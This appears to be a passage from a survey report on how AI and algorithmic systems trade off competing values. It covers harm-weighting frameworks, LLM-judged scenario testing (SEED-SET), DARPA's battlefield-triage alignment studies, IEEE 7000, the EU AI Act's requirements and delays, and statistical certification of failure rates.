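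In the example of the two diagnostic systems, a privacy minimum of 0.5 rules out system A whatever the weights. The drawback is that a system scoring 0.49 fails however accurate it is, while one scoring 0.51 passes. A minimum resembles what the philosopher James Griffin called "discontinuity", in which, once there is enough of one value, any amount of a second value outranks any further amount of the first.

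Griffin called strict priority "trumping". De Fine Licht and Folland apply a limited version, in which preventing significant harm takes precedence over proportionate benefits. An employment agency, for example, should avoid wrongly cutting off people's benefits before it pursues small gains in efficiency. The limit to significant harm matters because if privacy had strict priority over accuracy at every level, a system with a privacy score of 0.81 and an accuracy of 0.20 would rank above B. Almost any system has some chance of causing serious harm, so administrators must also make a trade-off when they decide how probable a harm has to be before the priority applies.

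Counting harms more than benefits is less rigid. De Fine Licht and Folland divide the weight of each benefit by 1.5, so a benefit must be more than one and a half times as large as a harm to outweigh it. A benefit of 80 counts as 53, which is too small to outweigh a harm of 60, but a benefit of 100 counts as 67 and is enough. A large enough benefit can still outweigh a grave harm, so this remedy also needs minimum levels. De Fine Licht and Folland arrived at 1.5 by adjusting the number until it gave consistent results in standard philosophical examples, and they advise agencies to refine it.

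The extra weight for harm can also favour whichever system is already in place. Suppose two hospitals agree on all the facts and values, including that A's advantage in accuracy is worth 12 points and B's advantage in privacy is worth 10. The hospital that uses B keeps it, because switching to A would bring a benefit of 12, which counts as 8, and a harm of 10. The hospital that uses A keeps it, because switching to B would bring a benefit of 10, which counts as 6.7, and a harm of 12.

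Administrators should also check the arithmetic before using the framework. It rates each harm from 1 to 5 for severity, for how avoidable it is and for whether it would have happened anyway. De Fine Licht and Folland argue that avoidable harms that would not otherwise happen should count most. But their formula subtracts the last two ratings from 6 before multiplying, so an agency that followed the printed scoring key would give these harms the least weight. For the Dutch case they suggest ratings of 5, 4 and 5 and call the result a high ethical concern. The formula gives 5 × 2 × 1 = 10 out of a possible 125, whereas multiplying the ratings directly gives 100. One of their sample tables uses the scales in the opposite direction, which fits the formula, so the mistake is probably in the scoring key.

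In *Expected Moral Shortfall for Ethical Competence in Decision-making Models*, Aijaz, Mutharaju and Kumar (2026) offer a related remedy for machine learning that adds a penalty during training for the morally worst cases.

### Choosing among the options that remain

De Fine Licht and Folland show how to narrow down options without a common scale. In their example, a city needs a way to allocate scarce public housing and has four candidates:

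| Option | Strengths and weaknesses |
| --- | --- |
| Deep learning model | Very accurate, but uses social media data without consent |
| Interpretable model | Slightly less accurate, treats groups more equally, uses only data people agreed to share |
| Points system | Transparent, treats groups equally, but is the least accurate of the three new options |
| First come, first served | Worse than the interpretable model on both accuracy and equal treatment |

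The city first removes any option that is worse than another on at least one value and better on none, which eliminates first come, first served. It then removes options that do worse under every reasonable interpretation of vague terms such as "fairness". De Fine Licht and Folland say this eliminates the deep learning model, but only after the city has banned the use of data without consent. The elimination depends mostly on the ban, since the model's accuracy might otherwise have kept it on the list. The interpretable model and the points system remain because each is better than the other on one value.

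Tossing a coin would give applicants no reason for how the city treats them. De Fine Licht and Folland recommend deliberation followed by a vote. The city should publish its reasons, include the people affected, and let them appeal and have the decision revised. This process gives the losing side an explanation, though it doesn't show that the winning side was right.

They also apply the framework to the Dutch cases and conclude that the original designs should have been suspended or redesigned. This is weak evidence that the framework works, because everyone already knew what had gone wrong. They acknowledge that the example does not validate the framework and propose testing it in pilot studies in public agencies.

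### Any system that acts makes a trade

Defenders of the weighted sum can reply that any system that has to act trades values off anyway. If the car takes 66 minutes instead of 60, it trades six minutes for some reduction in emissions, even if its designers called the two goals incomparable. An analyst with logs from enough journeys could infer an exchange rate between them, much as researchers did for the old lung allocation policy.

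Minimum levels also involve trade-offs. Rejecting diagnostic system A for its poor privacy score lowers accuracy by 0.2. If accuracy means the share of cancers that a system finds, the hospital will miss 200 more cancers for every 1,000 patients who have one. The privacy rule may still be right, but the people who set it should have to say that they accept these missed cancers.

The reply is correct about consequences, but it doesn't show that the values share a scale. Chang's argument that a justified choice requires a comparison gives the reply some support, but a comparison doesn't require a common unit. A choice also doesn't always reveal an exchange rate. If the car picks between its goals at random, an analyst can calculate an average rate from its logs, even though nobody judged that rate to be right. Some participants in the kidney experiments preferred to flip a coin, and a weight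 inferred from their flips would be just as misleading.

Handing the decision to a person doesn't avoid the trade-off either. When the car asks whether it may exceed the 72 minutes, the driver has to weigh the delay against the emissions, probably with less information than the car has. Unless the car records the question, the options and the answer, nobody can later find out which value the driver put first.

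## Power grids and medical triage: testing a system against stated values

In the cases so far, designers mostly built people's values into a system as they developed it. An organisation can also require the finished system to pass a test against stated values before anyone relies on it. The tester needs a measure for each value, situations in which to try the system, and a pass mark, which works like the accepted-risk thresholds in safety certification.

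Choosing which situations to test is difficult. Suppose a system that manages a power grid treats poor districts badly in 1% of situations. A tester who tries 100 situations at random has a 37% chance of missing the problem (0.99^100 ≈ 0.37). More trials would help, but each may need a simulation that takes a lot of computing power, and someone has to judge the results. *SEED-SET* (Parashar, Li and colleagues, 2026), from researchers at MIT and the defence company Saab, describes a method that searches for the situations most worth testing and uses a language model to judge the results.

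### How SEED-SET chooses a test

SEED-SET combines two statistical models. The first predicts the measurable outcomes y of a scenario x, such as cost and reliability. The second gives those outcomes a score h(y) for how well they fit a stakeholder's values. Both are Gaussian processes, which attach a margin of uncertainty to every prediction, wider where data are scarcer. Splitting the problem makes learning easier, because a power-grid scenario can have 40 technical settings but only four outcomes. It also lets stakeholders judge outcomes instead of technical settings, which few of them could assess.

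Nobody can observe h directly, so the second model learns it from pairwise comparisons, using the same formula as the individual models in Pittsburgh.

To choose the next test, the method adds up three quantities for each candidate scenario: how much the test should reduce uncertainty about outcomes, how much it should reduce uncertainty about the stakeholder's judgement, and the score that the second model expects. With invented numbers:

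| Scenario | Information about outcomes | Information about judgement | Expected score | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 1.3 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 |

The method tests B first, although A has a higher expected score, because testing B would reveal more. Once B's outcomes are known, its first two numbers fall and A is tested next. In practice, the method picks two scenarios at a time so that it can compare them. Information and preference have no common unit, so adding them raises the same difficulty as a weighted sum of accuracy and privacy. If the scale of the scores were doubled, A's total would be 2.0 and B's 1.6, and the search would explore less.

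OpenAI's language model GPT-4o makes the comparisons. Its prompt describes the task, lists the outcomes of two scenarios and gives a criterion. The model then outputs 1 or 2. Parashar says in MIT News' *Evaluating the ethics of autonomous systems* that a person who sees hundreds or thousands of scenarios can get tired and become inconsistent. Some of the inconsistency in the kidney experiments, though, seemed to come from people changing their minds, which a tester would want to know about. SEED-SET assumes that a stakeholder's preferences stay fixed.

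### The power-grid and traffic experiments

For the power grid, Parashar and colleagues used two standard test networks, with 5 and 30 connection points. Each scenario was a plan specifying which locations would get a small local power source and how much reactive power (which helps keep voltages stable) each source could supply. The four outcomes were how even the voltage was across the network, the total cost, how well the plan served rural or underserved areas ("priority"), and resilience. The researchers prompted GPT-4o to choose the plan with the higher priority score, or the cheaper plan if the two priority scores were within 0.5 of each other, and to ignore voltage evenness and resilience.

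To grade the plans that each search method found, the researchers wrote a formula, priority − 0.5 × cost, that approximates the preferences in the prompt. Over five runs per method, SEED-SET reached higher scores than every baseline on both networks. Three of the baselines came from Keswani and colleagues' work on active learning for kidney choices. One of these, a single Gaussian process that predicts judgements directly from the settings without using the outcomes, beat random sampling on the small network but failed on the large one. The other two failed on both. On the small network, SEED-SET also beat four versions of an existing method that separates learning preferences from running experiments. Across their experiments, Parashar and colleagues report that SEED-SET found up to twice as many optimal test cases as the baselines.

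The formula does not quite match the instruction, as three invented plans show:

| Plan | Priority | Cost | Priority − 0.5 × cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1.0 | 3 | −0.5 |
| B | 0.6 | 2 | −0.4 |
| C | 0.2 | 1 | −0.3 |

Under the instruction, B beats A and C beats B, because each pair is within 0.5 on priority and the winner is cheaper. But A beats C, because their priority scores differ by 0.8. These preferences are circular, so no method that gives each plan a single score can reproduce them, including the formula and SEED-SET's second model. The problem affects only plans with similar priority scores. As a check, the researchers had GPT-4o compare many of the plans head to head, and the resulting ratings roughly followed the formula. Still, whoever wrote the instruction probably did not intend circular preferences, and a tester who reads only the final scores would not detect them.

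The search in the power-grid experiment also worked more as a design tool than as a test of a finished system, because it varied the plans themselves and looked for good ones.

The traffic experiment is closer to a test, because the route-planning program stayed fixed while the search varied the start and destination of the trip. The two outcomes were the length of the route and a penalty that rises when the route passes near schools or crowds of pedestrians. The researchers told GPT-4o to prefer trips on which both were high, so the search looked for trips that would stress the planner. They scored the results by adding the two outcomes. SEED-SET again beat random sampling and the single Gaussian process, which got stuck at a local optimum.

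However, a trip can score high on both outcomes because it crosses the whole city, even if the planner found the safest route. A fairer test would compare the chosen route with the best available alternative. It would also need a pass mark, because SEED-SET produces a list of revealing cases and leaves users to decide whether the system passes. Users can't base that mark on the share of bad cases in the list. SEED-SET searches for bad cases, so their share is a poor guide to how often they will occur in use.

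### Whether a prompt can represent a community's values

No community took part in these experiments, and Parashar and colleagues state that their work involved no research with human subjects. MIT News reports that they still need to run a user study to see whether the scenarios help with real decisions. The experiments therefore show only that the search efficiently finds scenarios that match a preference described in a prompt. In the main power-grid experiment, the prompt described the preference so completely that a few lines of ordinary code could have made the comparisons.

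A language model has more to contribute when the instructions are vaguer. In one experiment, GPT-4o had to find a fair compromise between four roles on the larger network. The researchers listed what each role cared about:

| Role | Cares about |
| --- | --- |
| Policymaker | Fairness, priority |
| Utility operator | Resilience, cost |
| Community advocate | Fairness, priority |
| Market operator | Cost |

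When Parashar and colleagues removed cost from the utility operator's list, the search settled on more expensive plans that gave underserved areas better service. They see this as evidence that the method responds to stakeholders, and it is. But it also means that one word in a prompt changed the trade-off between cost and service to poor areas, and nobody stated an exchange rate that an auditor could check. The researchers also wrote the lists themselves, and a real community advocate might well have added cost, since poor households worry about their electricity bills.

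In a third experiment, on a firefighting drone, rewording the prompt, changing the randomness of the answers and switching to two other OpenAI models made little difference. Average scores stayed between 5.2 and 5.4, with a standard deviation of about 0.6. This is evidence of reliability, though a language model that consistently misunderstood a community would also pass this check.

The only comparison with human data concerned travel between Sydney and Melbourne. After seeing 12 real travellers as examples, the language model judged which of two invented travellers was more likely to fly. The travellers it picked resembled real air passengers in travel time and party size, but had 52% higher incomes and waited nearly twice as long at the terminal. Parashar and colleagues attribute these differences to the simulator that generated the travellers, which is plausible. Even a perfect match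 would have shown only that the language model can predict how people travel, not what they think is fair.

Other research gives reasons for doubt. On kidney choices, language models differed measurably from people, particularly in how rarely they declined to choose. According to *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (2025), research on AI agents that would represent a patient's wishes about future care is at an early stage. The paper also points out that human proxies often reinterpret or override a patient's preferences under stress, so a language model could be an improvement without being perfect.

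To support the assumption that the language model can stand in for residents, researchers would have to ask residents to compare the same pairs of outcomes, repeat some pairs, and check how well the model predicts answers it has not seen. They should judge its accuracy against how often residents give the same answer to a repeated pair, and report results separately for each group. If 70% of residents prefer lower bills in some comparison and 30% prefer better rural service, a language model that always answers "lower bills" agrees with 70% of them, but its answers would lead SEED-SET to represent the community as nearly unanimous.

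The researchers could then run the whole search twice, once with residents' answers and once with the language model's. If both searches find the same failures, the language model is good enough for this purpose, even if it gets some comparisons wrong. The user study that MIT News describes tests whether the scenarios are useful, so it could succeed without showing whether they reflect anyone's values.

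### Describing a medic by measurable attributes

The In the Moment programme at DARPA, the US military's research agency, deals with decisions on which trusted experts disagree, above all battlefield triage, where a medic decides whom to treat first. DARPA's *Developing Algorithms that Make Decisions Aligned with Human Experts* (2022) explains that ordinary evaluation doesn't work for these decisions because there is no agreed right answer to compare with. Instead, the programme describes how people decide and checks whether an algorithm decides in a similar way. The programme's manager, Turek (2024), in *DARPA's In the Moment (ITM) Program*, defines trust as a person's willingness to delegate difficult decisions to the algorithm.

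The descriptions consist of "key decision-maker attributes", which *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (2024) drew from earlier research and interviews with triage experts. The attributes include risk aversion, fairness and "moral desert", meaning how far a medic favours patients who seem to deserve care. Each scenario offers choices that the researchers labelled high or low on an attribute.

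Cohn, Bixler and colleagues (2025) focused on two attributes in *Modeling Human Decision Attributes to Enhance AI Trustworthiness*. A medic high in "volume of life" tries to save as many people as possible, for instance by treating several moderately injured patients before one who is critically injured. A medic high in "quality of life" favours patients who are expected to function well afterwards.

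They represent a person's attribute as a probability distribution over many decisions, because people don't apply their priorities with perfect consistency. Alignment is the similarity between the person's distribution P and the algorithm's distribution Q. They measure it with the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

JSD(P, Q) = ½ D(P‖M) + ½ D(Q‖M),

where M is the average of P and Q, and D(P‖M) is the sum of P × log₂(P/M) over all possible choices. The result is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. Suppose each decision has only two options, and a medic chooses the one that saves more lives in 80% of cases. An algorithm that does so in 60% of cases has a divergence of 0.03 from the medic, and one that does so in 20% has a divergence of 0.28.

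This compares overall patterns rather than individual decisions. If a medic chooses to save more lives in five cases out of ten, and an algorithm does so only in the other five, their distributions are identical even though they disagree in all ten cases.

### Whether medics trust an algorithm that decides as they would

The programme's first phase covered triage by small military units. In their first study, Cohn and colleagues used 28 questions to show that ten people fell into distinguishable decision-making styles. They then tested whether alignment predicts trust. Participants saw the decisions of unnamed decision-makers, without knowing whether these were people or algorithms. They rated how much they trusted each one and how willing they would be to delegate to it.

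In a dry run with 32 medics, doctors, nurses and paramedics, alignment did not significantly predict trust for either attribute. The researchers blamed unclear scenarios and too few questions, about 12 per attribute when an accurate profile needs 30 to 50. For the full evaluation, they added an estimate of how severe each patient's injuries were and showed participants the options each decision-maker had rejected. They also cut the scenarios to six questions each, which makes the shortage of questions worse. Someone who favours saving more lives 70% of the time has about a one-in-four chance of doing so in three or fewer of six cases, and so of appearing to have no such preference.

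Alignment now predicted trust and delegation for volume of life, but the results for quality of life were weak and inconsistent. Cohn and colleagues then developed a new way to score the attributes. They used a separate group's answers to estimate how likely someone with a given attribute level is to make each choice, then used those estimates to infer each participant's level from their choices. With the new scores, alignment predicted trust for both attributes. This is promising, but they developed the method because the quality-of-life results were weak and applied it to the same data, so it needs to be tested on a new sample. *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action*, a summary by Kitware, one of the contractors, describes the first phase simply as a success.

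The programme's evaluation team has since reported stronger results for other attributes. In *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, McVay, de Visser and colleagues tested 64 military medical staff on four attributes: favouring patients who are less to blame for the situation, favouring one's own unit, protecting one's own safety, and searching for more casualties rather than treating those already found. When participants had to choose between an algorithm aligned with them on several attributes and a baseline without such alignment, they chose the aligned one 85% of the time. According to Kitware, 85% is also DARPA's target for the second phase, up from 60%.

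Alignment was much more weakly related to trust ratings, with a correlation of 0.22 to 0.23, so it accounted for about 5% of the variation in trust. The two results are compatible because someone who trusts both algorithms almost equally still has to pick one, and a slight preference is enough to decide it. Alignment therefore seems to matter for which algorithm medics would choose, but their trust in an algorithm depends mostly on other things.

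A British trial in October 2025 used the same methods to test merit, affiliation, and the quality and quantity of life. *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield*, published in March 2026 by Dstl, the UK's defence laboratory, describes the trial but gives no results.

### Whether matching an expert makes a decision right

DARPA borrowed the idea of comparing an algorithm with a range of experts from medical imaging. Radiologists outline the same organ slightly differently, and an algorithm's outline counts as good if it falls within their range. The radiologists' outlines scatter around the organ's real edge, but when two medics disagree about whether to save more lives or treat the most critical patient, there may be no correct answer that both approximate. If matching a trusted expert made a decision right, an algorithm could also make either choice right by switching experts.

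*ALIGN* (2025) describes an injured thief and an injured person who tried to stop the theft. A language model without special instructions treats the thief first because the thief's injuries are worse. When the researchers prompt it to give high weight to moral desert, it matches that target by treating the other person first, although the thief is more seriously injured. The First Geneva Convention allows medics to prioritise patients only for urgent medical reasons, so matching a medic who favours deserving patients, or patients from the medic's own unit, could mean copying a violation. Cohn and colleagues similarly warn that an algorithm aligned with a strong concern for quality of life might put patients with severe disabilities last. They want personal profiles to supplement medical doctrine rather than override it.

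Matching can give odd results even when the expert's priorities are admirable. Kitware's algorithm has a language model rate each option on an attribute, then picks the option whose rating is closest to the medic's level. If the medic's level for saving lives is 0.8 and the options are rated 0.3, 0.7 and 1.0, it picks the one rated 0.7. The medic presumably wanted to save as many people as possible and sometimes fell short, for reasons that may not apply to this case.

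Trust doesn't show that a decision is right either. *Intuitive judgements towards artificial intelligence verdicts of moral transgressions* (Liu and Moore, 2025) reports three experiments that asked 804 people about AI verdicts on possible prejudice. Their trust depended partly on whether the verdict's political context fitted their existing beliefs. Medics who prefer an algorithm with their own priorities may likewise trust it partly because it agrees with them. *The Alignment Target Problem* (Chen and Xie, 2026) cites studies in which people judge humans and AI systems differently for the same behaviour, so even a perfect imitation of a good medic might not be what people want from a machine.

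DARPA has not claimed that a match makes a decision right, and its *When Should Machines Decide?* (2024) treats it as an open question whether AI needs to reflect the morals of trustworthy people at all. The programme measures willingness to delegate, which matters because medics won't use an algorithm they distrust. But the question becomes more pressing as supervision decreases. DARPA's *Developing Trustworthy AI to Inform Decisions When Every Moment Counts* (2023) reports that Turek expected people to be able to override the algorithm, whereas Kitware describes the second phase as aiming for delegation without a human in the loop.

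Researchers would need separate evidence that matching a system to stated values leads to good decisions. Part of the question is factual. A medic who passes over a critical patient to save three others is predicting the outcome, and researchers can check such predictions against what happened to real patients. They could also show medics four algorithms, two with priorities similar to the medics' own and two with different priorities, with one in each pair making medical errors. If medics delegate to the error-prone algorithm with similar priorities, their trust is a poor guide to an algorithm's quality.

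The moral part needs the judgement of people who might be patients. Value-sensitive design classes the casualties as indirect stakeholders, and none of these studies collected their views. Soldiers and civilians could say which priorities they would accept if they did not know which casualty they would be. If they rejected priority for the medic's own unit, the designers should remove that attribute from the profile, however much medics trusted an algorithm that included it.

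That would still leave cases in which the rules allow two options and the medical evidence favours neither. It is reasonable for the algorithm to match the medic in charge in those cases, because that medic has to answer for the decision. Two patients with the same injuries could get different treatment depending on who is on duty, so an outsider would need a record of whose profile the algorithm was using.

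## Standards and law: a record that outsiders can check

One line of text could record which medic's profile a triage algorithm follows, or which prompt set the priorities for a power grid. In most cases, developers decide whether to keep such a record and who may read it. The engineering standard IEEE 7000 describes how to keep one, but organisations follow it voluntarily. The European Union's AI Act will make parts of the record compulsory for many high-risk systems from December 2027.

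### The steps of value-based engineering

The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional body that writes technical standards, spent five years developing IEEE 7000 and published it in 2021. The International Organization for Standardization adopted it in 2022. The standard builds on a book by Sarah Spiekermann of the Vienna University of Economics and Business. A method called value-based engineering condenses the standard into three steps.

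Suppose a city wants an AI tool that predicts which tenants will lose their homes within a year, so it can offer rent assistance to those at the highest risk. (The example and its numbers are invented.) The city first describes how people would use the tool and whom it would affect, including landlords, caseworkers and the families who just miss out on help. It also checks whether the project is legally, socially and ethically feasible, and how much control it would have over its suppliers. If a data company refuses to let anyone inspect its records, the city learns this before signing a contract. The result is a "concept of operations", a description of the tool in use that people can react to.

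In the second step, the team looks for the values at stake by asking questions from several ethical perspectives:

| Perspective | Question | Possible answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Utilitarianism | Whom does the tool benefit or harm? | A family just below the cut-off loses its home |
| Virtue ethics | How does using it affect people's character? | Caseworkers who follow the ranking for years stop listening to tenants |
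| Duty ethics | Which principles does it affect? | The city promised confidentiality to people who reported domestic violence |
| Local culture | What do people here see differently? | The model treats three generations in one flat as a warning sign, but the families consider it normal |

A team that counted only harms and benefits might overlook the broken promise if nobody suffered measurable damage from it. Using several ethical theories partly answers Manders-Huits's complaint that value-sensitive design lacks one. But the theories only help people find values, and they can lead to different decisions. A utilitarian might want the model to use the domestic-violence reports because it would then find more tenants in danger, while someone who puts duties first might forbid their use.

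The team then groups the effects by value, ranks the groups and enters them in a value register. Organisations that use value-based engineering are expected to share this register and a statement of their ethical policy. In the third step, the team derives "ethical value requirements" from the ranked values and works out what could prevent the system from meeting them. A threat analysis is enough for a low-risk system, but a high-risk one needs a more detailed impact assessment.

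### One value, from the register to a test

For the city's promise of confidentiality, the entries could look like this:

| Entry | Content |
| --- | --- |
| Effect | Tenants who reported violence to a city service fear that the housing office will find out |
| Value | Confidentiality |
| Ethical value requirement | These reports must not affect a tenant's ranking unless the tenant agrees |
| Threat | Caseworkers copy details of a report into the general housing file, and the model learns from them |
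| Technical requirement | Remove such notes before training, then add one to each of 1,000 test files and confirm that no ranking changes |
| Organisational requirement | A named official approves every new source of data |

The entries resemble van de Poel's values hierarchy but add a specific way the system could fail. An auditor can run the test without training in ethics, and can read upward in the table to see why the test exists. Passing the test doesn't prove that the city has kept its promise. If tenants who remove a partner from the lease often lose their homes, the model may learn this pattern and so respond to signs of violence in data that nobody thought to exclude.

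The table also doesn't show how many more households the model would miss because of the promise. Suppose 500 households are going to lose their homes, and the model would find 300 of them with the reports and 280 without. If confidentiality ranks above accuracy, the engineers have to leave the reports out, whether that means missing 20 more households or 200. The register should therefore state that the city accepts missing about 20 more households. If monitoring later shows that the real figure is 60, officials have a reason to reopen the decision, perhaps by asking more tenants for consent.

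Several organisations have taken up the method. Vienna's city government announced in October 2024 that it would use value-based engineering to improve its online portal for residents, and a training company used it when introducing new business software. The European Defence Agency has published a white paper that recommends the method for the design of all systems. Austrian Standards, the national standards body, certifies people who know the standard.

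This shows that organisations find the method usable, but not that it changed their products. Researchers could test whether it does by giving several teams the same brief, having only some of them use the method, and asking people who don't know which teams used it to compare the designs. An easier test draws on one of the method's own principles, that an organisation should consider giving up an investment if it cannot resolve an ethical concern. A register that records an abandoned project or a rejected data source is better evidence that the method influenced decisions than one that only matches every value to a requirement.

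### What the AI Act will require

The AI Act divides most duties between providers, who develop a system or have it developed and put it on the market, and deployers, who use it. In the housing example, a software company might be the provider and the city the deployer. The European Commission's overview of the law, *AI Act*, lists high-risk uses such as sorting job applications, scoring exams and deciding who gets a loan. A tool that allocates public help with rent would very probably count as high-risk too. A points system that a committee wrote by hand, like most of the US lung score, might not count as AI, in which case the Act would not apply to its weights even in Europe.

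The risk-management duty comes closest to requiring a value judgement. *Article 9*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, requires a provider to identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, reduce them through design as far as is technically feasible, and add safeguards against those it cannot eliminate. The remaining risk must be "judged to be acceptable", but the article gives no number for this. Providers must also test the system against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that they have set beforehand and that suit the system's purpose. The housing company could decide in advance that its model must find 50% of the tenants who will lose their homes, or 80%. An authority that thought 50% too low would have to argue that it doesn't suit the system's purpose.

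The provider also has to write technical documentation. The European Commission's *Annex IV* requires it to cover the key design choices and the reasons for them, the goal the system optimises, and how much each parameter matters. It must also report the system's accuracy for particular groups of people and explain why the performance measures are appropriate. Good documentation would therefore expose many of the choices that otherwise look purely technical, such as predicting healthcare spending instead of medical need.

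Annex IV requires providers to record "decisions about any possible trade-off", but only for the technical solutions they adopt to meet the Act's own requirements. A company that gives up some accuracy to make its model more robust has to record that. It is less clear that the company has to record missing 20 households to keep a promise of confidentiality, unless that counts as part of the design rationale.

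Article 12 requires high-risk systems to log events automatically while they run. An inspector could use the log and the documentation together to check whether the system applied the documented threshold to a particular tenant. The log alone would show what happened, but not the reason for the threshold.

Public bodies, private providers of public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance have a further duty before they first use most kinds of high-risk system. The European Commission's *Article 27* requires them to assess the system's impact on fundamental rights. They have to describe:

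- the process in which they will use the system
- how long and how often they will use it
- which groups it is likely to affect
- the specific risks of harm to those groups
- how people will oversee it
- what they will do if the harm occurs, including how people can complain

They must send the results to the national market surveillance authority, which supervises compliance, and update the assessment when circumstances change. The list covers harms and responses to them, but not the benefits that are supposed to justify those harms. It also omits the reasons for accepting more risk for one group than another, so an assessment can be complete without stating a trade-off.

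### What applies in December 2026

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them a few days beforehand.

| Rules | Status on 5 December 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| Bans on practices such as social scoring | In force since February 2025, with a ban on AI-generated intimate images without consent and child abuse material added on 2 December 2026 |
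| Rules for general-purpose AI models | In force since August 2025 |
| Risk management, documentation, logging and rights assessments for listed uses such as education and public benefits | Postponed to 2 December 2027 |
| Risk management, documentation and logging for AI in regulated products such as medical devices | Postponed to 2 August 2028 |

Systems already in use when the rules start can comply later or, in some cases, not at all. A company that sells a high-risk system to one private insurer in November 2027 can keep selling the same model afterwards without meeting the new requirements, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply, so a city that buys its housing tool just before the rules start could use it for more than two and a half years without the record.

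The Digital Omnibus also simplified some of the paperwork. Small and medium-sized companies, and somewhat larger ones, will be able to use a shorter form for their technical documentation. Deployers may reuse relevant parts of a data protection impact assessment, which EU privacy law already requires in many cases. This saves work where the requirements overlap, but that assessment concentrates on how an organisation handles personal data. It may barely address cases where a family provided all the right data and still got no help.

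The main official reason for the delay was that the technical standards were late. A provider that follows a "harmonised" standard is legally presumed to comply with the corresponding rules. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, in October 2026, and the rest are still in development. IEEE 7000 is not a harmonised standard under the Act, so a company that keeps an exemplary value register must still show separately that it complies.

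### Consultation and publication

The Act does not require anyone to ask affected people what they want, so the city could complete its assessment without speaking to any tenants. The only suggestion of consultation for rights assessments is in the explanatory part of the law, where *Recital 96* states that deployers "could involve" representatives of affected groups, independent experts and civil society organisations where appropriate.

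The Act also doesn't require developers to publish their trade-offs. The technical documentation is for national authorities and the bodies that assess compliance. The public gets a database, and the European Commission's *Annex VIII* specifies its contents. Providers enter the system's purpose, a "basic and concise" description of its data and logic, and in most areas the instructions for use. They don't have to enter what the system optimises for or where its thresholds are. A company could use an optional field, meant for a link to more information, to publish its value register.

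Deployers that have to register also enter a summary of their rights assessment. The European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* about the database explains that only public authorities, EU institutions and those acting on their behalf have to register, and that the public can't see entries from some security-related areas. A bank that scores loan applicants must assess the impact on their rights and send the results to the authority, but the applicants therefore have no right under these rules to read even a summary.

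National equality bodies and similar authorities may request documentation in accessible language from the market surveillance authority when they need it for their work. A tenant who suspects discrimination could complain to one of these bodies, which could then read documentation that the tenant cannot access.

People who take part in a consultation also need to know whether it had any effect. A useful record would list each substantial request, with either the change developers made in response or their reason for rejecting it. OPTN's published documents let readers trace one change, the switch from one-year to five-year survival, back to participants' comments. The AI Act would not require the city to record that anyone had commented or how it had responded.

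### Agreeing on a failure rate before the test

The Act does not set an acceptable level of risk, so a provider may end up choosing the standard by which it is judged. Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, propose taking that choice away from providers. Their model is aviation, where a critical function such as flight control may fail no more than once in a billion hours. Experts arrived at that figure through decades of deliberation, and engineers must then meet it.

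In stage one of Levy and Perl's proposal, a public authority sets the highest acceptable failure rate, δ, and the range of conditions, ε, in which the system has to work. It publishes both, with its reasons, before the test. Levy and Perl compare this to a speed limit, which also implies that society accepts some accidents in return for mobility. Their framework doesn't specify how the authority should reach its decision, but they think the decision must be defensible to the people the system affects.

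In stage two, a statistical test estimates how often the system fails. Levy and Perl illustrate it with a camera system that brakes for pedestrians. The tester takes images in which the system correctly recognises a pedestrian and adds disturbances such as glare, scratches on the lens or sensor noise. For each disturbed image, the tester records how confident the system is in its best wrong answer. If these values follow a normal distribution, possibly after a mathematical transformation, the tester can calculate how likely a disturbance is to cause a mistake. Averaging over all the images gives an estimated failure rate, to which the tester adds a margin for chance. For n images and a permitted error probability α, a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of

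t = √(ln(1/α) / 2n).

The system passes if the estimate plus the margin is no higher than δ. Suppose the authority sets δ, the failure rate it allows, at 2% and wants 99% confidence, so α is 0.01. With 23,026 images, the margin is one percentage point. A system with an estimated failure rate of 0.9% passes, because adding the margin gives 1.9%. One with an estimated rate of 1.2% fails, though it would have passed if the authority had allowed 2.5%. Anyone who objects to the result can see whether they disagree with the measurement or with the limit.

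The method needs far more samples for the limit Levy and Perl use in their own example, one failure in a billion hours, as in aviation. The developer can calculate the number in advance, as they point out. If the limit were one failure in a billion images, the formula would require about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ images, even if the estimated failure rate were zero. A computer that tested a million images a second would need about 73,000 years. A bound designed for rare events would need 4.6 billion independent tests without a failure, which is at least imaginable in a simulator. The method's accuracy is also a problem at this scale. In one check on a language model, it estimated that the model withstood typing errors 94.44% of the time, while an exhaustive count gave 94.61%. That error of 0.17 percentage points hardly matters for a limit of 2%, but it is more than a million times larger than one in a billion.

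The authority can also divide the total risk between different conditions. Here is an invented budget for a limit of 0.2%:

| Condition | Share of driving | Highest failure rate allowed | Contribution to total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Glare | 10% | 0.5% | 0.05% |
| Scratched lens | 1% | 5% | 0.05% |
| Sensor noise | 100% | 0.08% | 0.08% |
| Total | | | 0.18% |

The system meets the limit, but someone who steps in front of a car whose lens is scratched faces a failure rate 25 times the limit. If an authority applied the same method to the housing tool, it could accept a 5% failure rate for a minority that makes up 1% of tenants. Levy and Perl leave fairness to other rules, so an authority that cares about fairness would have to set a separate limit for each group.

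The test also starts only from images that the system already gets right, so it measures only whether good performance survives a disturbance. A system that misses 100 of 1,000 pedestrians in perfect conditions, but never misses the other 900 when their images are disturbed, would get an estimated failure rate of zero. The authority would need another limit for ordinary misses. It would also need one for braking when nobody is there, because a rate for missed pedestrians does not balance misses against needless braking.

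The braking example is a proof of concept, and Levy and Perl did not certify a real product. Separating the two stages still seems right whichever statistical test people use, because it prevents a developer from testing a system first and then declaring the result acceptable. The range of conditions needs as much public scrutiny as the failure rate, because Levy and Perl allow the developer to certify the system for a narrower range when the statistical assumptions fail and mark the rest as uncertified. For example, a certificate that excludes heavy rain may be accurate but of little use to pedestrians in a rainy city like Bergen.

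### Outsiders who look at the process

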